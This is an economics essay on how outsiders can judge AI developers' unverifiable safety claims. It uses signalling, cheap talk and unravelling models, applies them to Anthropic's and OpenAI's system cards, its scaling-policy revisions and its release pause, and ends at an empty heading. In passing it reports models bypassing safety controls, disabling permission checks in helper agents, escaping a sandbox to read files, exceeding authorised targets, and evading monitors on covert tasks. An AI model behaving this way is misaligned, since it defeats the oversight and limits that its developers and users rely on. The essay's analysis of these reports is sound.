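# Signalling and audits of unverifiable safety claims by AI developers

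## What developers claim about safety and why outsiders cannot check it

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) publish statements about how safe their systems are and how carefully they run them. Investors, users and outside evaluators rely on these statements but can check only part of them. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1970s in other markets, where the seller knows the quality of the goods and the buyer has to infer it from the seller's words and conduct, or from whatever inspection the seller allows. Much of that work applies to AI developers, but some does not, mainly because the harms are rare and severe and developers do not fully know the quality of what they sell.

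On 1 September 2026, the US developer Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". CB-2 is Anthropic's name for the ability to help develop novel chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise need to recruit. Three weeks later, Anthropic made the same claim about another model, Claude Opus 5.5, in that model's *System Card* (2026).

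An outsider would need the model without its safeguards to check the claim. Claude Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, has the same underlying model but blocks certain high-risk biology tasks, and Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted. A subscriber who asks about pathogens and gets a refusal learns something about the safeguards, but not what the model could do without them.

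The outsider would also need specialists, and specialists disagree. Two of the chemistry experts whom Anthropic enlisted rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The plant-disease specialists scored marginally higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the generalists. Anthropic concluded that the model does not replace scarce expertise, because it weighed this result, which alone might suggest the opposite, against the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only experts catch.

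Even with the full results, an outsider could not check the claim without knowing which results would have counted as crossing the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter as thezvi, made this complaint about the system card for the model's next version in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agreed with the company's CB-2 decision but wanted to know what higher score would have reversed it.

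### Claims about models, practices and future conduct

The idea of treating safety as a set of claims for others to check goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by the developer OpenAI and outside co-authors. OpenAI's summary describes several parties that need to verify something: a user who wants to confirm a promise of privacy, a regulator who has to trace the steps to an accident, an academic without industry's computing power, and a developer that wonders whether its rivals cut corners. The report recommends ten mechanisms, including third-party auditing, incident sharing, and audit trails for safety-critical systems. It also warns that verifiable claims are only one part of trustworthy development, and that much depends on laws and their enforcement.

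Some claims are that a model lacks a dangerous capability, as with CB-2, or that it behaves well. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. Outsiders can verify such claims before or after release if the developer gives them the model in the right form. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the non-profit evaluator METR and a group named Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026.

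Testing is expensive. For a single test of biological sequence design, Anthropic and its partner Dyno Therapeutics compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 skilled people. Anthropic ran most of its other evaluations of that model in-house, and Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of the industry's testing remains inside the companies. Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic acknowledged that this makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict. OpenAI noted a similar limitation in its system card for Astra. Outsiders would face this problem even if they had enough access to rerun every test.

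Developers also make claims about their internal practices. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI wrote that it monitors all of the model's tool-using work for outside customers for signs of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what people intended), and that this system "parallels our internal setup", which customers cannot see. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, or launching helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. To judge that figure, an outsider would need to know what share of use Anthropic monitors and how often the monitor misses something. Anthropic also reported that the model is among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report*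 (2026), from August, has an appendix on the monitoring and its limitations, but the company published the report with redactions.

Employees can check claims of this sort at any time, and an auditor can do so if the developer opens its records and lets its staff answer questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how much work an audit takes, although it assessed the speed of Anthropic's research, not its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to this one question for eleven weeks (more than half a year of work for one person), held about fifteen interviews and took no payment from Anthropic.

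*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping other developers go faster, but accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Readers of the assessment therefore have to trust METR for much of what it saw. The AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale from January 2026, are meant to grade how far such trust should go.

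The remaining claims are promises about future conduct, such as pausing training if a certain danger appears or building a defence by a certain date. Promises with a date are easier to track. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method for finding jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) that works at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bounty programme. The company marked the goal as complete on 6 October in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anyone can confirm that the announcement came before the target date, but the public has only Anthropic's own comparison as evidence that the method matches the bounty programme.

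A conditional promise is harder to check, because nobody can observe whether the developer keeps it until the condition is met, and the developer usually decides whether it has been met. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company wrote in its system card of 9 November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 had not met this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, observed that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go.

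Mowshowitz was less charitable, arguing that Anthropic could not rule out having already passed the threshold, because its own estimate of the acceleration was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. METR's estimate was 1.9 times, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. It was still unclear after eleven weeks inside the company whether the threshold had been passed, and an outsider would have had to work that out to know whether a promise tied to it had come due.

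### Goods whose quality the buyer never learns

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, which buyers cannot judge even after use, or only at great expense. Repairs are the usual example, because a motorist who pays for a new gearbox can be satisfied with it and still not know whether the old one would have lasted.

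A few facts about AI safety are search goods, such as whether a system card exists or whether a policy names a date. How often a model refuses harmless requests is an experience good, and regular users of Fable 5.2 could have noticed that it blocked requests about 55% less often than its predecessor. The claims that matter most are credence goods for nearly everyone. A subscriber can use Fable 5.1 for years without learning whether the underlying model could substitute for a weapons specialist. The category depends on who is asking, since a government institute with the unrestricted model and its own biologists can learn a good deal in a few weeks. Claims about internal practice remain credence goods for anyone without access to the developer's premises. A promise about future conduct is a credence good until its condition arises, and remains one afterwards if outsiders cannot see that it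 has arisen.

The comparison with repairs is imperfect because AI customers have less reason to pay for checks. A motorist bears the cost of a bad gearbox and so has some reason to seek a second opinion, but most victims of a catastrophic misuse of AI would be people who had bought nothing from the developer.

A developer's type and its actions may both be hidden from the buyer. Hidden type is a lasting disposition to be careful or careless about delivering the advertised safety. Hidden action is what a developer does at a particular time, such as whether it ran its monitors last month. A careful developer may still skip a check under pressure before a launch, and a careless one may behave impeccably while an auditor is present. The distinction affects the remedy, because evidence of type helps outsiders decide whom to trust, whereas inspections and penalties change which actions are worthwhile,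 even for an untrustworthy developer.

Most of the theory assumes that the seller knows the quality of its goods. This is a fair assumption about a developer's internal practices, since the developer can find out whether its monitors ran, but it is only partly true of models. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic warned prospective investors in its S-1, the registration statement a US company files before selling shares to the public, that emergent capabilities may be discovered only after deployment. A false claim about a model may therefore be an honest mistake, and an outsider who discovers one cannot immediately conclude that the developer is careless.

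### What evidence should do to belief

Suppose that there are two sorts of developer, careful and careless, and that outsiders at first think a given developer careful with probability 0.4. The figure is a supposition to make the arithmetic concrete; nobody has measured it. Bayes' rule gives the probability they should hold after seeing a piece of evidence:

P(careful | evidence) = 0.4a ÷ (0.4a + 0.6b)

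Here *a* is the probability that a careful developer would produce the evidence, and *b* is the probability that a careless one would. How much the evidence shifts the belief from 0.4 depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. If both developers are equally likely to produce the evidence, the belief stays at 0.4, however impressive the evidence looks.

A clean record is weak evidence that a developer is careful when the harm is rare. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and a careless one has a 1% chance. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is 0.995 for the careful developer and 0.951 for the careless one, so five clean years raise an observer's belief that the developer is careful only from 0.4 to 0.41. Raising it to 0.9 would take nearly 290 clean years. A single catastrophe would lower it to about 0.06, but only after the harm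 had happened. The calculation also overstates the value of a clean record because it treats the risk as constant. Developers replace their models every few months, and a record earned with last year's model is poor evidence about this year's.

Smaller incidents are more frequent and so more informative, if outsiders hear of them. For example, during external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (an isolated test environment) to read files outside it, and Anthropic reported the incident. A developer that searches less thoroughly will find and report fewer such cases, so a short list of incidents could mean either that the model is safer or that the developer did not look hard enough.

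Outsiders can learn how careful a developer is before an incident occurs, through signalling or screening. In signalling, the informed party, here the developer, acts to reveal whether it is careful, as when Anthropic invited METR to examine its research. In screening, the uninformed party sets a test, offer or demand to which careful and careless developers will respond differently. For example, an investor might refuse to buy shares until an auditor has reviewed the monitoring logs. The same audit can serve either purpose, depending on who asked for it.

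In this example, the signal is a detailed safety report. The 40% of developers who are careful always publish one, and so does a share *m* of the careless developers. Outsiders who see a report should therefore put the probability that its publisher is careful at 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6*m*).

- If no careless developer publishes (*m* = 0), the probability is 1. When this outcome is stable, meaning that neither sort of developer gains by changing its behaviour, economists speak of a separating equilibrium. Usually it is stable because imitation would cost a careless developer more than the trust is worth.
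- If half of them publish (*m* = 0.5), the probability is 0.57. This is partial pooling: the report raises trust and proves nothing.
- If all of them publish (*m* = 1), the probability stays at 0.4. This is pooling, and outsiders learn nothing from the fact of publication, though they may still learn something from the contents.

Pooling does not require anyone to lie. A law that obliges every developer to publish a report would produce it too.

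### Safety-washing

Critics call it safety-washing when a developer deliberately presents itself as safer than its conduct warrants. The term is modelled on greenwashing, the same practice with environmental claims. A developer might set up a safety team and publicise it but give it little power, or it might choose the definition of safety that is easiest to meet and report progress on that.

Some people object that safety-washing is much harder to identify than greenwashing. An outsider can measure a factory's carbon emissions and compare them with what the company advertises, but there is no agreed standard for adequate AI safety. A researcher who thinks catastrophic risks are remote and works on bias or medical errors instead may sincerely call that safety work. The accusation of safety-washing can therefore become a way to attack anyone with a different view of the problem.

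The objection is strong against a charge that a developer's precautions are inadequate, but weaker where the developer has made a specific claim. An auditor needs only the company's records, not a theory of adequate safety, to check whether monitoring covers the share of internal use that the company advertises. The history of the CB-2 threshold raises both kinds of question. Anthropic used to define the threshold as significant help to threat actors, and later narrowed it to the replacement of scarce world-leading expertise. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz called the new version strictly harder to cross and therefore a weakening of the policy. He also criticised the company for calling the change a clarification in a system card when it had called it a revision in the policy itself. Any reader can compare the two wordings and see that the threshold changed. Biosecurity experts could reasonably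 disagree about whether it is now in the wrong place, so a charge of safety-washing that depends on the answer is hard to prove.

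## When a claim or a costly act tells careful developers from careless ones

A developer that engages in safety-washing relies on outsiders to believe it. Whether they should believe it depends on what a careless developer would have to give up to appear careful.

A developer can announce at no cost that it puts safety first, and nobody punishes it if the claim is untrue. If outsiders treated such announcements as proof of care, every careless developer would make one too, because careless developers want investors' money and users' trust as much as careful ones do. This would produce pooling, and outsiders' belief would stay at 0.4.

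Economists call a claim cheap talk if anyone can make it at no expense and the listener can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still convey information when the speaker and the listener want partly the same outcome. A developer that tells a hospital which of its two models handles medical records better has little reason to lie, since it sells both. But a careless developer has a strong reason to claim it is careful, unless it expects a penalty for lying, such as a fine.

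Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and increasingly delegate parts of them to one another. An agent's entry in a public registry lists its skills but not how often it succeeds, so reliable and unreliable agents publish the same entry. Callers can't tell them apart and give them all an average level of trust, which is too little for providers to recover the cost of making an agent reliable. Providers therefore stop investing in reliability, and the average falls. George Akerlof described the same decline in the used-car market in 1970, where sellers of bad cars ("lemons") drive out sellers of good ones. Unreliability also compounds when agents delegate in a chain. If three agents are each right 85% of the time, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time.

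Mittal proposes tests and reputation records that would make a false claim do its maker more harm than good. The argument is theoretical, with no data from real registries. Penalties deter lies but do less to prevent honest mistakes, and the failure that most concerns Mittal is an agent that is confidently wrong about its own competence. This weakens the comparison to cars, because Akerlof's seller knows that the car is bad.

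### Spence's condition

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained how education could prove workers' ability to employers who cannot observe it. Education could do this even if it taught nothing useful, as long as less able workers found it harder to complete. Similarly, an act can show that an AI developer is careful if a careless developer would lose more by doing it than it would gain from being believed careful, and a careful developer would lose less than that gain.

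Suppose that investors value a developer at 100 if they are sure it is careful and at 20 if they are sure it is careless. If they have no signal and a prior of 0.4 that any given developer is careful, they value every developer at 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52. Now suppose that a developer can open its monitoring records to an outside auditor for a year. This costs a careful developer 10, mostly in staff time. A careless developer would also have to build the monitoring it had only claimed to have, so whether opening the records tells the two apart depends on how much that costs.

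| Cost of the signal to a careless developer | Careless developers that imitate | Belief after the signal | Careful developer is left with | Careless developer is left with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | None | 1 | 90 | 20 |
| 50 | 40% | 0.625 | 60 | 20 |
| 20 | All | 0.40 | 42 | 32 |
| No signal available | – | 0.40 | 52 | 52 |

If imitating a careful developer costs a careless one 90 but raises its valuation by 80, the careless developer won't do it, and observers can tell the two types apart.

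When the signal costs 50, a careless developer gains by imitating if few others do and loses if all of them do. Imitation settles at the level where a careless developer does equally well either way. If *μ* is the belief that a developer who signals is careful, then 20 + 80*μ* − 50 = 20, so *μ* is 0.625. By Bayes' rule, 40% of careless developers must be imitating to produce this belief. The signal raises belief from 0.40 to 0.625, and outsiders who rely on it will be wrong about three in eight of the developers who send it.

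When open records cost careless developers 20, they all keep them too, and outsiders learn nothing. Careful developers then end up with 42, instead of the 52 they would have if the signal did not exist. They would do even worse by stopping, because outsiders would assume that a developer without open records was careless and value it at 20.

A costly act works as a signal through the difference in its cost to careful and careless developers, so a high cost alone is not enough. If opening the records cost both types 50, careful developers would be left with 20, which is what they would get if everyone thought them careless. Nobody has measured this difference in cost for any real act by an AI developer.

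### Beliefs about unexpected acts

These results depend on what outsiders would think of an act they did not expect. Suppose no developer opens its records, and outsiders would consider any developer that did so no better than average. No developer would then gain by trying, and outsiders would never have to revise their opinion. This outcome is also stable, but it rests on a belief that seems unreasonable. Game theorists have proposed several rules, called refinements, to exclude such beliefs.

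*Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), by In-Koo Cho and David Kreps, introduced the intuitive criterion, under which outsiders may not attribute an unexpected act to a type that would lose by it even if they then held the most favourable belief about that type. If opening its records lowers a careless developer's payoff by 50, that developer would end with at most 50, less than the 52 it gets if nobody signals. Outsiders must therefore conclude that a developer that opens its records is careful. Careful developers would then open their records and end with 90, so the criterion rules out the outcome in which nobody signals. If opening its records lowers a careless developer's payoff by only 20, that developer could end with 80, so the criterion rules out nothing.

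Under D1, a stricter rule, outsiders attribute the unexpected act to the type of developer that would gain from it under the wider range of reactions. If the act costs 20, a careful developer gains when outsiders who see it put the probability that the developer is careful above 0.525, while a careless one gains only when they put it above 0.65. Outsiders therefore attribute the act to the careful developer, which rules out this silent outcome too.

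If developers can do more of the same act, D1 usually rules out the outcome in which all of them signal. Suppose that each further year of open records costs a careful developer 10 and a careless one 20. Because extending the period costs the careful developer less, outsiders assume that any developer that extends it is careful. Imitating for four years would cost a careless developer 80, which is all it could gain. The careful developer pays 40 and is left with 60.

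Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, shows that pooling can survive D1 when technology makes imitation easy. His model concerns people who use AI to write job applications. Weaker applicants save more effort with AI and start using it at a lower level of polish than stronger applicants do. Over some range, improving a letter further takes less effort for a weak applicant using AI than for a strong one still writing by hand. A slightly better letter is then no longer evidence of a stronger applicant, and a strong applicant would have to write a much better one to stand out.

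With the numbers above, pooling survives D1 if two conditions hold. The shared act must cost a careless developer no more than 32, its gain when outsiders value it at 52 instead of 20. Standing out must also cost a careful developer at least 48 more, since full recognition would add only 48. Partial pooling can survive when the shared act costs a careless developer between 32 and 80. If it costs 50, careful developers do not try to stand out when doing so would cost them more than another 30.

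Vaccari did not model AI developers, but they can also use AI to draft long and competent safety reports. This probably helps a developer most when it has done little of the underlying work. Vaccari's model includes evidence that applicants cannot easily produce with AI, such as a supervised work trial. Enough of this evidence guarantees separation, while a smaller amount may only reduce full pooling to partial pooling. The nearest equivalent for a developer is a test that outside evaluators run themselves. METR spent eleven weeks on a single question, which suggests that such tests are in short supply.

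### Four ways to pay for a signal

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, applied the idea of costly signals to AI. They wrote mainly for governments that need to judge rivals' intentions, and they distinguished four kinds of signal by when and how the sender bears the cost. The same categories appear in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political-science paper on why states struggle to reveal private information credibly.

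| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the outset, whatever it does next | Large investment in test facilities |
| Instalment costs | Over time, whatever it does next | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the outset, but it can earn some back | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

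One case study compares OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card that described the model's risks in some detail. In the think tank's account, researchers received the card well, but it did less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had set off a rush among competitors. Anthropic had held back its model, Claude, until another company offered something similar. Imbrie and his co-authors treated the revenue it gave up as an instalment cost and the delay as a credible signal of restraint. Toner was a member of OpenAI's board when the study came out.

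The comparison shows that a developer can weaken one signal with another. It is less convincing as evidence that Anthropic's delay met Spence's condition. The four categories describe how the sender incurs the cost of a signal, but a careless developer could sometimes bear that cost just as easily. In 2022 Anthropic was a young company with no consumer product, and nobody knew how well a chatbot would sell. The revenue it gave up looks large in hindsight, but a careless company in the same position might have expected to lose very little by waiting.

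A single act can also reveal only part of what outsiders want to know. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage asks for high confidence on several points at once: that a developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let anyone steal its technology; that its reports about its risks and how people use its systems are complete and accurate; and that it has no plans to do harm. Any change in its plans would also have to become visible early enough for others to respond. Brundage thought this bar was far higher than anything testing before release had achieved.

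The evidence needed to verify a safety claim may expose trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. Brundage's suggestions include an international system of rewards for people who report false claims, modelled on the bounties that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays to whistleblowers. Such a system would make false claims more costly than accurate ones, as Spence's condition requires, because a developer whose claims are accurate has little to fear from its staff.

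### Delaying a release

Delaying a release can distinguish careful developers from careless ones because both lose sales, but only careful ones want the time to test and repair their models. However, a developer whose model is not ready, or that lacks the computing power to serve it, also loses little by waiting and can present the delay as caution.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced it in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

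A good signal should raise a careful developer's share price, as in the worked example, where its valuation rises from 52 to 100 when the signal succeeds. The higher share price after the pause therefore doesn't show that the pause cost nothing or meant nothing. Investors may also have had other reasons to buy, such as believing that a model worth holding back must be powerful. The share price reflects the reward for pausing, but Spence's condition depends on what the same pause would cost a careless rival. If rivals expect the same reward, they also have more reason to imitate the pause.

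The idea that caution can also serve as advertising had already come up in April 2026, when Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that the company thought the model too good at cyberattacks to release publicly, and gave access only to selected partners so that defenders could prepare. Critics dismissed the warnings as hype. Anthropic responded with results: it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 of the worst vulnerabilities in important software, and Mozilla had fixed 271 issues in one version of Firefox (Washington Examiner's *Security expert*). These results support the claim that the model was powerful enough to give Anthropic a reason to restrict it, but they are weaker evidence that Anthropic would restrict a model if doing so brought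 no publicity.

Developers sometimes delay a release because a government asks them to. OpenAI reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in mid-2026 at the US government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had also called on companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. If careful and careless developers both comply with such requests, the delay may make the models safer, but it does not distinguish the two kinds of developer.

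### Publishing safety research

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) proposes asking how hard a signal is to fake, that is, to send without doing what it stands for. How hard safety research is to fake varies a good deal. A careless developer with enough money can hire good researchers, publish their papers and ignore the findings when it decides what to release. Some safety research also pays for itself because customers want models that follow instructions, so both careful and careless developers would fund it.

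Research is harder to fake when it reveals something damaging about the developer's own model. A careless developer probably has more such findings to hide, and would lose more by publishing them. Outsiders also learn more from work they can repeat. Mittal makes this point about AI agents, whose reliability figures become credible if they come with a named test, a sample size and a date. Similarly, a developer needs to release enough of its method for others to obtain the same result, which may be impossible if the result depends on a model that only the developer can use.

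A signal can also become less informative as people learn to reward it. If investors count safety papers, developers will produce more of them whether or not they change their practices. Vaccari cites studies of hiring in which written applications became less informative, and one in which employers turned to applicants' work histories instead. Outsiders could similarly look for releases that a developer changed or cancelled because of its own research.

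### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

A pledge to pause looks like the clearest case of tied hands, because breaking it would hurt the developer. Anthropic made one in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy described AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level (GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

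Anthropic always kept the right to revise the policy. The second version, of October 2024, also allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without adequate ones, provided that Anthropic admitted the overall danger and pressed the US government to regulate. In May 2025, the month it first activated the third level of safeguards, the company narrowed the security standard for that level. The standard had previously excluded theft by sophisticated insiders only if they worked for a state, but it now excluded theft by any sophisticated insider, according to Anthropic's version history (2026).

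Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, after Amodei and the board had approved it unanimously, and it removed the general pledge. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models able to speed up research dramatically. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. The old policy's stricter safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" them on its own. The new version also added regular Risk Reports and a non-binding roadmap of public safety goals.

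Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but such uncertain evidence persuaded few of them. US policy had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth. One company might be unable to achieve the highest levels of safeguards alone, since the RAND Corporation had judged that protection against the most capable state attackers was not yet achievable and would probably need government help. In the policy, Anthropic added that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Slashdot, Jared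 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it more fully in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he wrote that a unilateral pause had never been a core goal. He also said that the pledge distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to make a very damaging pause, so he felt enormous pressure to find that the model had not. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

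Some people argued that a pause would be valuable because it would be a costly signal of danger. Karnofsky replied that, in the political climate of early 2026, a pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help competitors raise money and recruit staff. He added that a developer in the lead is often more credible when it proposes that everyone stop, because it has the most to lose.

The critics mostly accepted that the old policy was unworkable, but complained that Anthropic had benefited from a promise it did not keep. Mowshowitz collected much of the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic in the AI safety community, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, had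 answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Habryka thought such assurances made it socially acceptable to work at Anthropic and quietened its critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, wrote that he had never believed the policy.

Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He rejected the idea that version 3.0 merely continued a policy that had always been open to revision. The old escape clause applied when another developer had crossed a threshold first, or was about to, and Anthropic would add little to the danger. Under the new policy, Anthropic could be the first to cross a threshold.

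### Whether a revocable pledge ties hands

A developer that can withdraw its pledge will compare what it would lose by withdrawing with what it would lose by pausing, and choose the smaller loss. Suppose a careless developer expects the condition for a pause to arise with probability 0.5, and would then lose 100 in trust by withdrawing, which is less than it would lose by pausing. The expected loss from making the pledge is 50, so 40% of careless developers in the worked example would make it. If withdrawing would lose them only 40, the expected loss would be 20 and all of them would make the pledge. The calculation overstates how well the pledge deters careless developers, because they gain trust immediately and any loss would come years later.

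Anthropic's pledge did have some effect. The company credits the policy with its stronger defences against jailbreaks, and Karnofsky doubted that it would have built them otherwise. He also disputed that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, since he had started pushing for the change a year before it happened. But the safeguards Anthropic built came at what it called "reasonable costs", and it changed the policy before a situation arose in which compliance would have meant a long pause. Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe such a policy would make any leading developer slow down significantly on its own.

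The pressure he described points to another weakness in the pledge, which is that Anthropic decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold. The pledge therefore discouraged it from admitting danger as well as from continuing in spite of it. A careless developer could avoid the pause without withdrawing its pledge, by finding that its models were still below the threshold. An outsider who saw no pause could not have told whether the models were safe or the assessment was lenient.

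Pledges of this kind therefore seem to bind developers only weakly, and outsiders can learn less from them than Anthropic's employees suggested. The withdrawal does not show that Anthropic is careless, because a careful company would also want to withdraw if a unilateral pause really would let worse developers take the lead. Habryka thought abandoning the policy was right, even though he wanted the company held to account. The withdrawal is a stronger reason to doubt the next pledge from any developer than to doubt Anthropic's character.

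Mowshowitz promised on 1 April 2026 to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. The pause of 30 November may test that promise. Anthropic paused voluntarily, and no pledge required it to. The pause applied to general release, whereas the 2023 pledge had also covered training new models.

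## Why developers disclose some safety evidence and withhold the rest

Outsiders have to wait to see whether a developer keeps a pledge, but test results already exist, and the developer can choose which ones to publish and when. Much of the evidence about AI safety is an exception to a well-known argument in economics, which holds that withholding should not work because outsiders will assume that anything a company hides is bad. The reasons for this exception help explain what developers choose to publish.

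### The unravelling argument

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it. These sellers may stay silent but cannot lie.

Suppose four developers have each tested how well their safeguards resist jailbreaks. If investors saw the results, they would value the developers at 90, 70, 50 and 30. Without the results, investors know these four values but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, they value each developer at the average of 60. That is too low for the best developer, so it publishes. Investors then value the remaining three at their average of 50, which gives the developer worth 70 a reason to publish.

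| Developers still silent | Value of a silent developer | Next to publish | Its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30 | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| 70, 50, 30 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| 50, 30 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | None | – |

Every developer except the worst gains by disclosing its safety evidence, so investors can infer that a developer that discloses nothing is the worst. Economists call this unravelling. Like Spence's condition, it produces a separating equilibrium, but it doesn't require a costly signal, because the worst developer has no good result to show and so cannot imitate the best.

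The argument assumes that publishing costs nothing, that outsiders know the developer has the result, that the developer must show either the whole result or none of it, and that readers notice when a developer is silent and assume the worst.

### Costly and hazardous evidence

Suppose that publishing costs each of the four developers 15. If all four again start out silent, the developers worth 90 and 70 still gain by publishing. The developer worth 50 would be left with 35 if it published, so it prefers to stay silent and be valued at 40, the average of the two developers that are still silent. Silence no longer identifies the worst developer, because the two lowest-valued developers both stay silent. Robert Verrecchia made this point about company disclosures in 1983.

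Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) say in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a developer that reports an incident could reveal trade secrets and security weaknesses, damage its reputation, or expose itself to lawsuits. Rivals that report nothing would avoid these risks.

The most thorough developers may run the greatest risk of helping malicious actors by publishing their safety evidence. A developer that has studied in detail how its model could help someone make a pathogen has more hazardous information to protect than one that gave the model a short quiz. If both disclose few details, an outsider cannot tell which was careful.

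Kolt and colleagues propose that developers send the most sensitive information only to governments, and share information about risks with one another anonymously where possible. This would make reporting easier and safer, but investors and users would still not see the evidence.

### Results that may not exist

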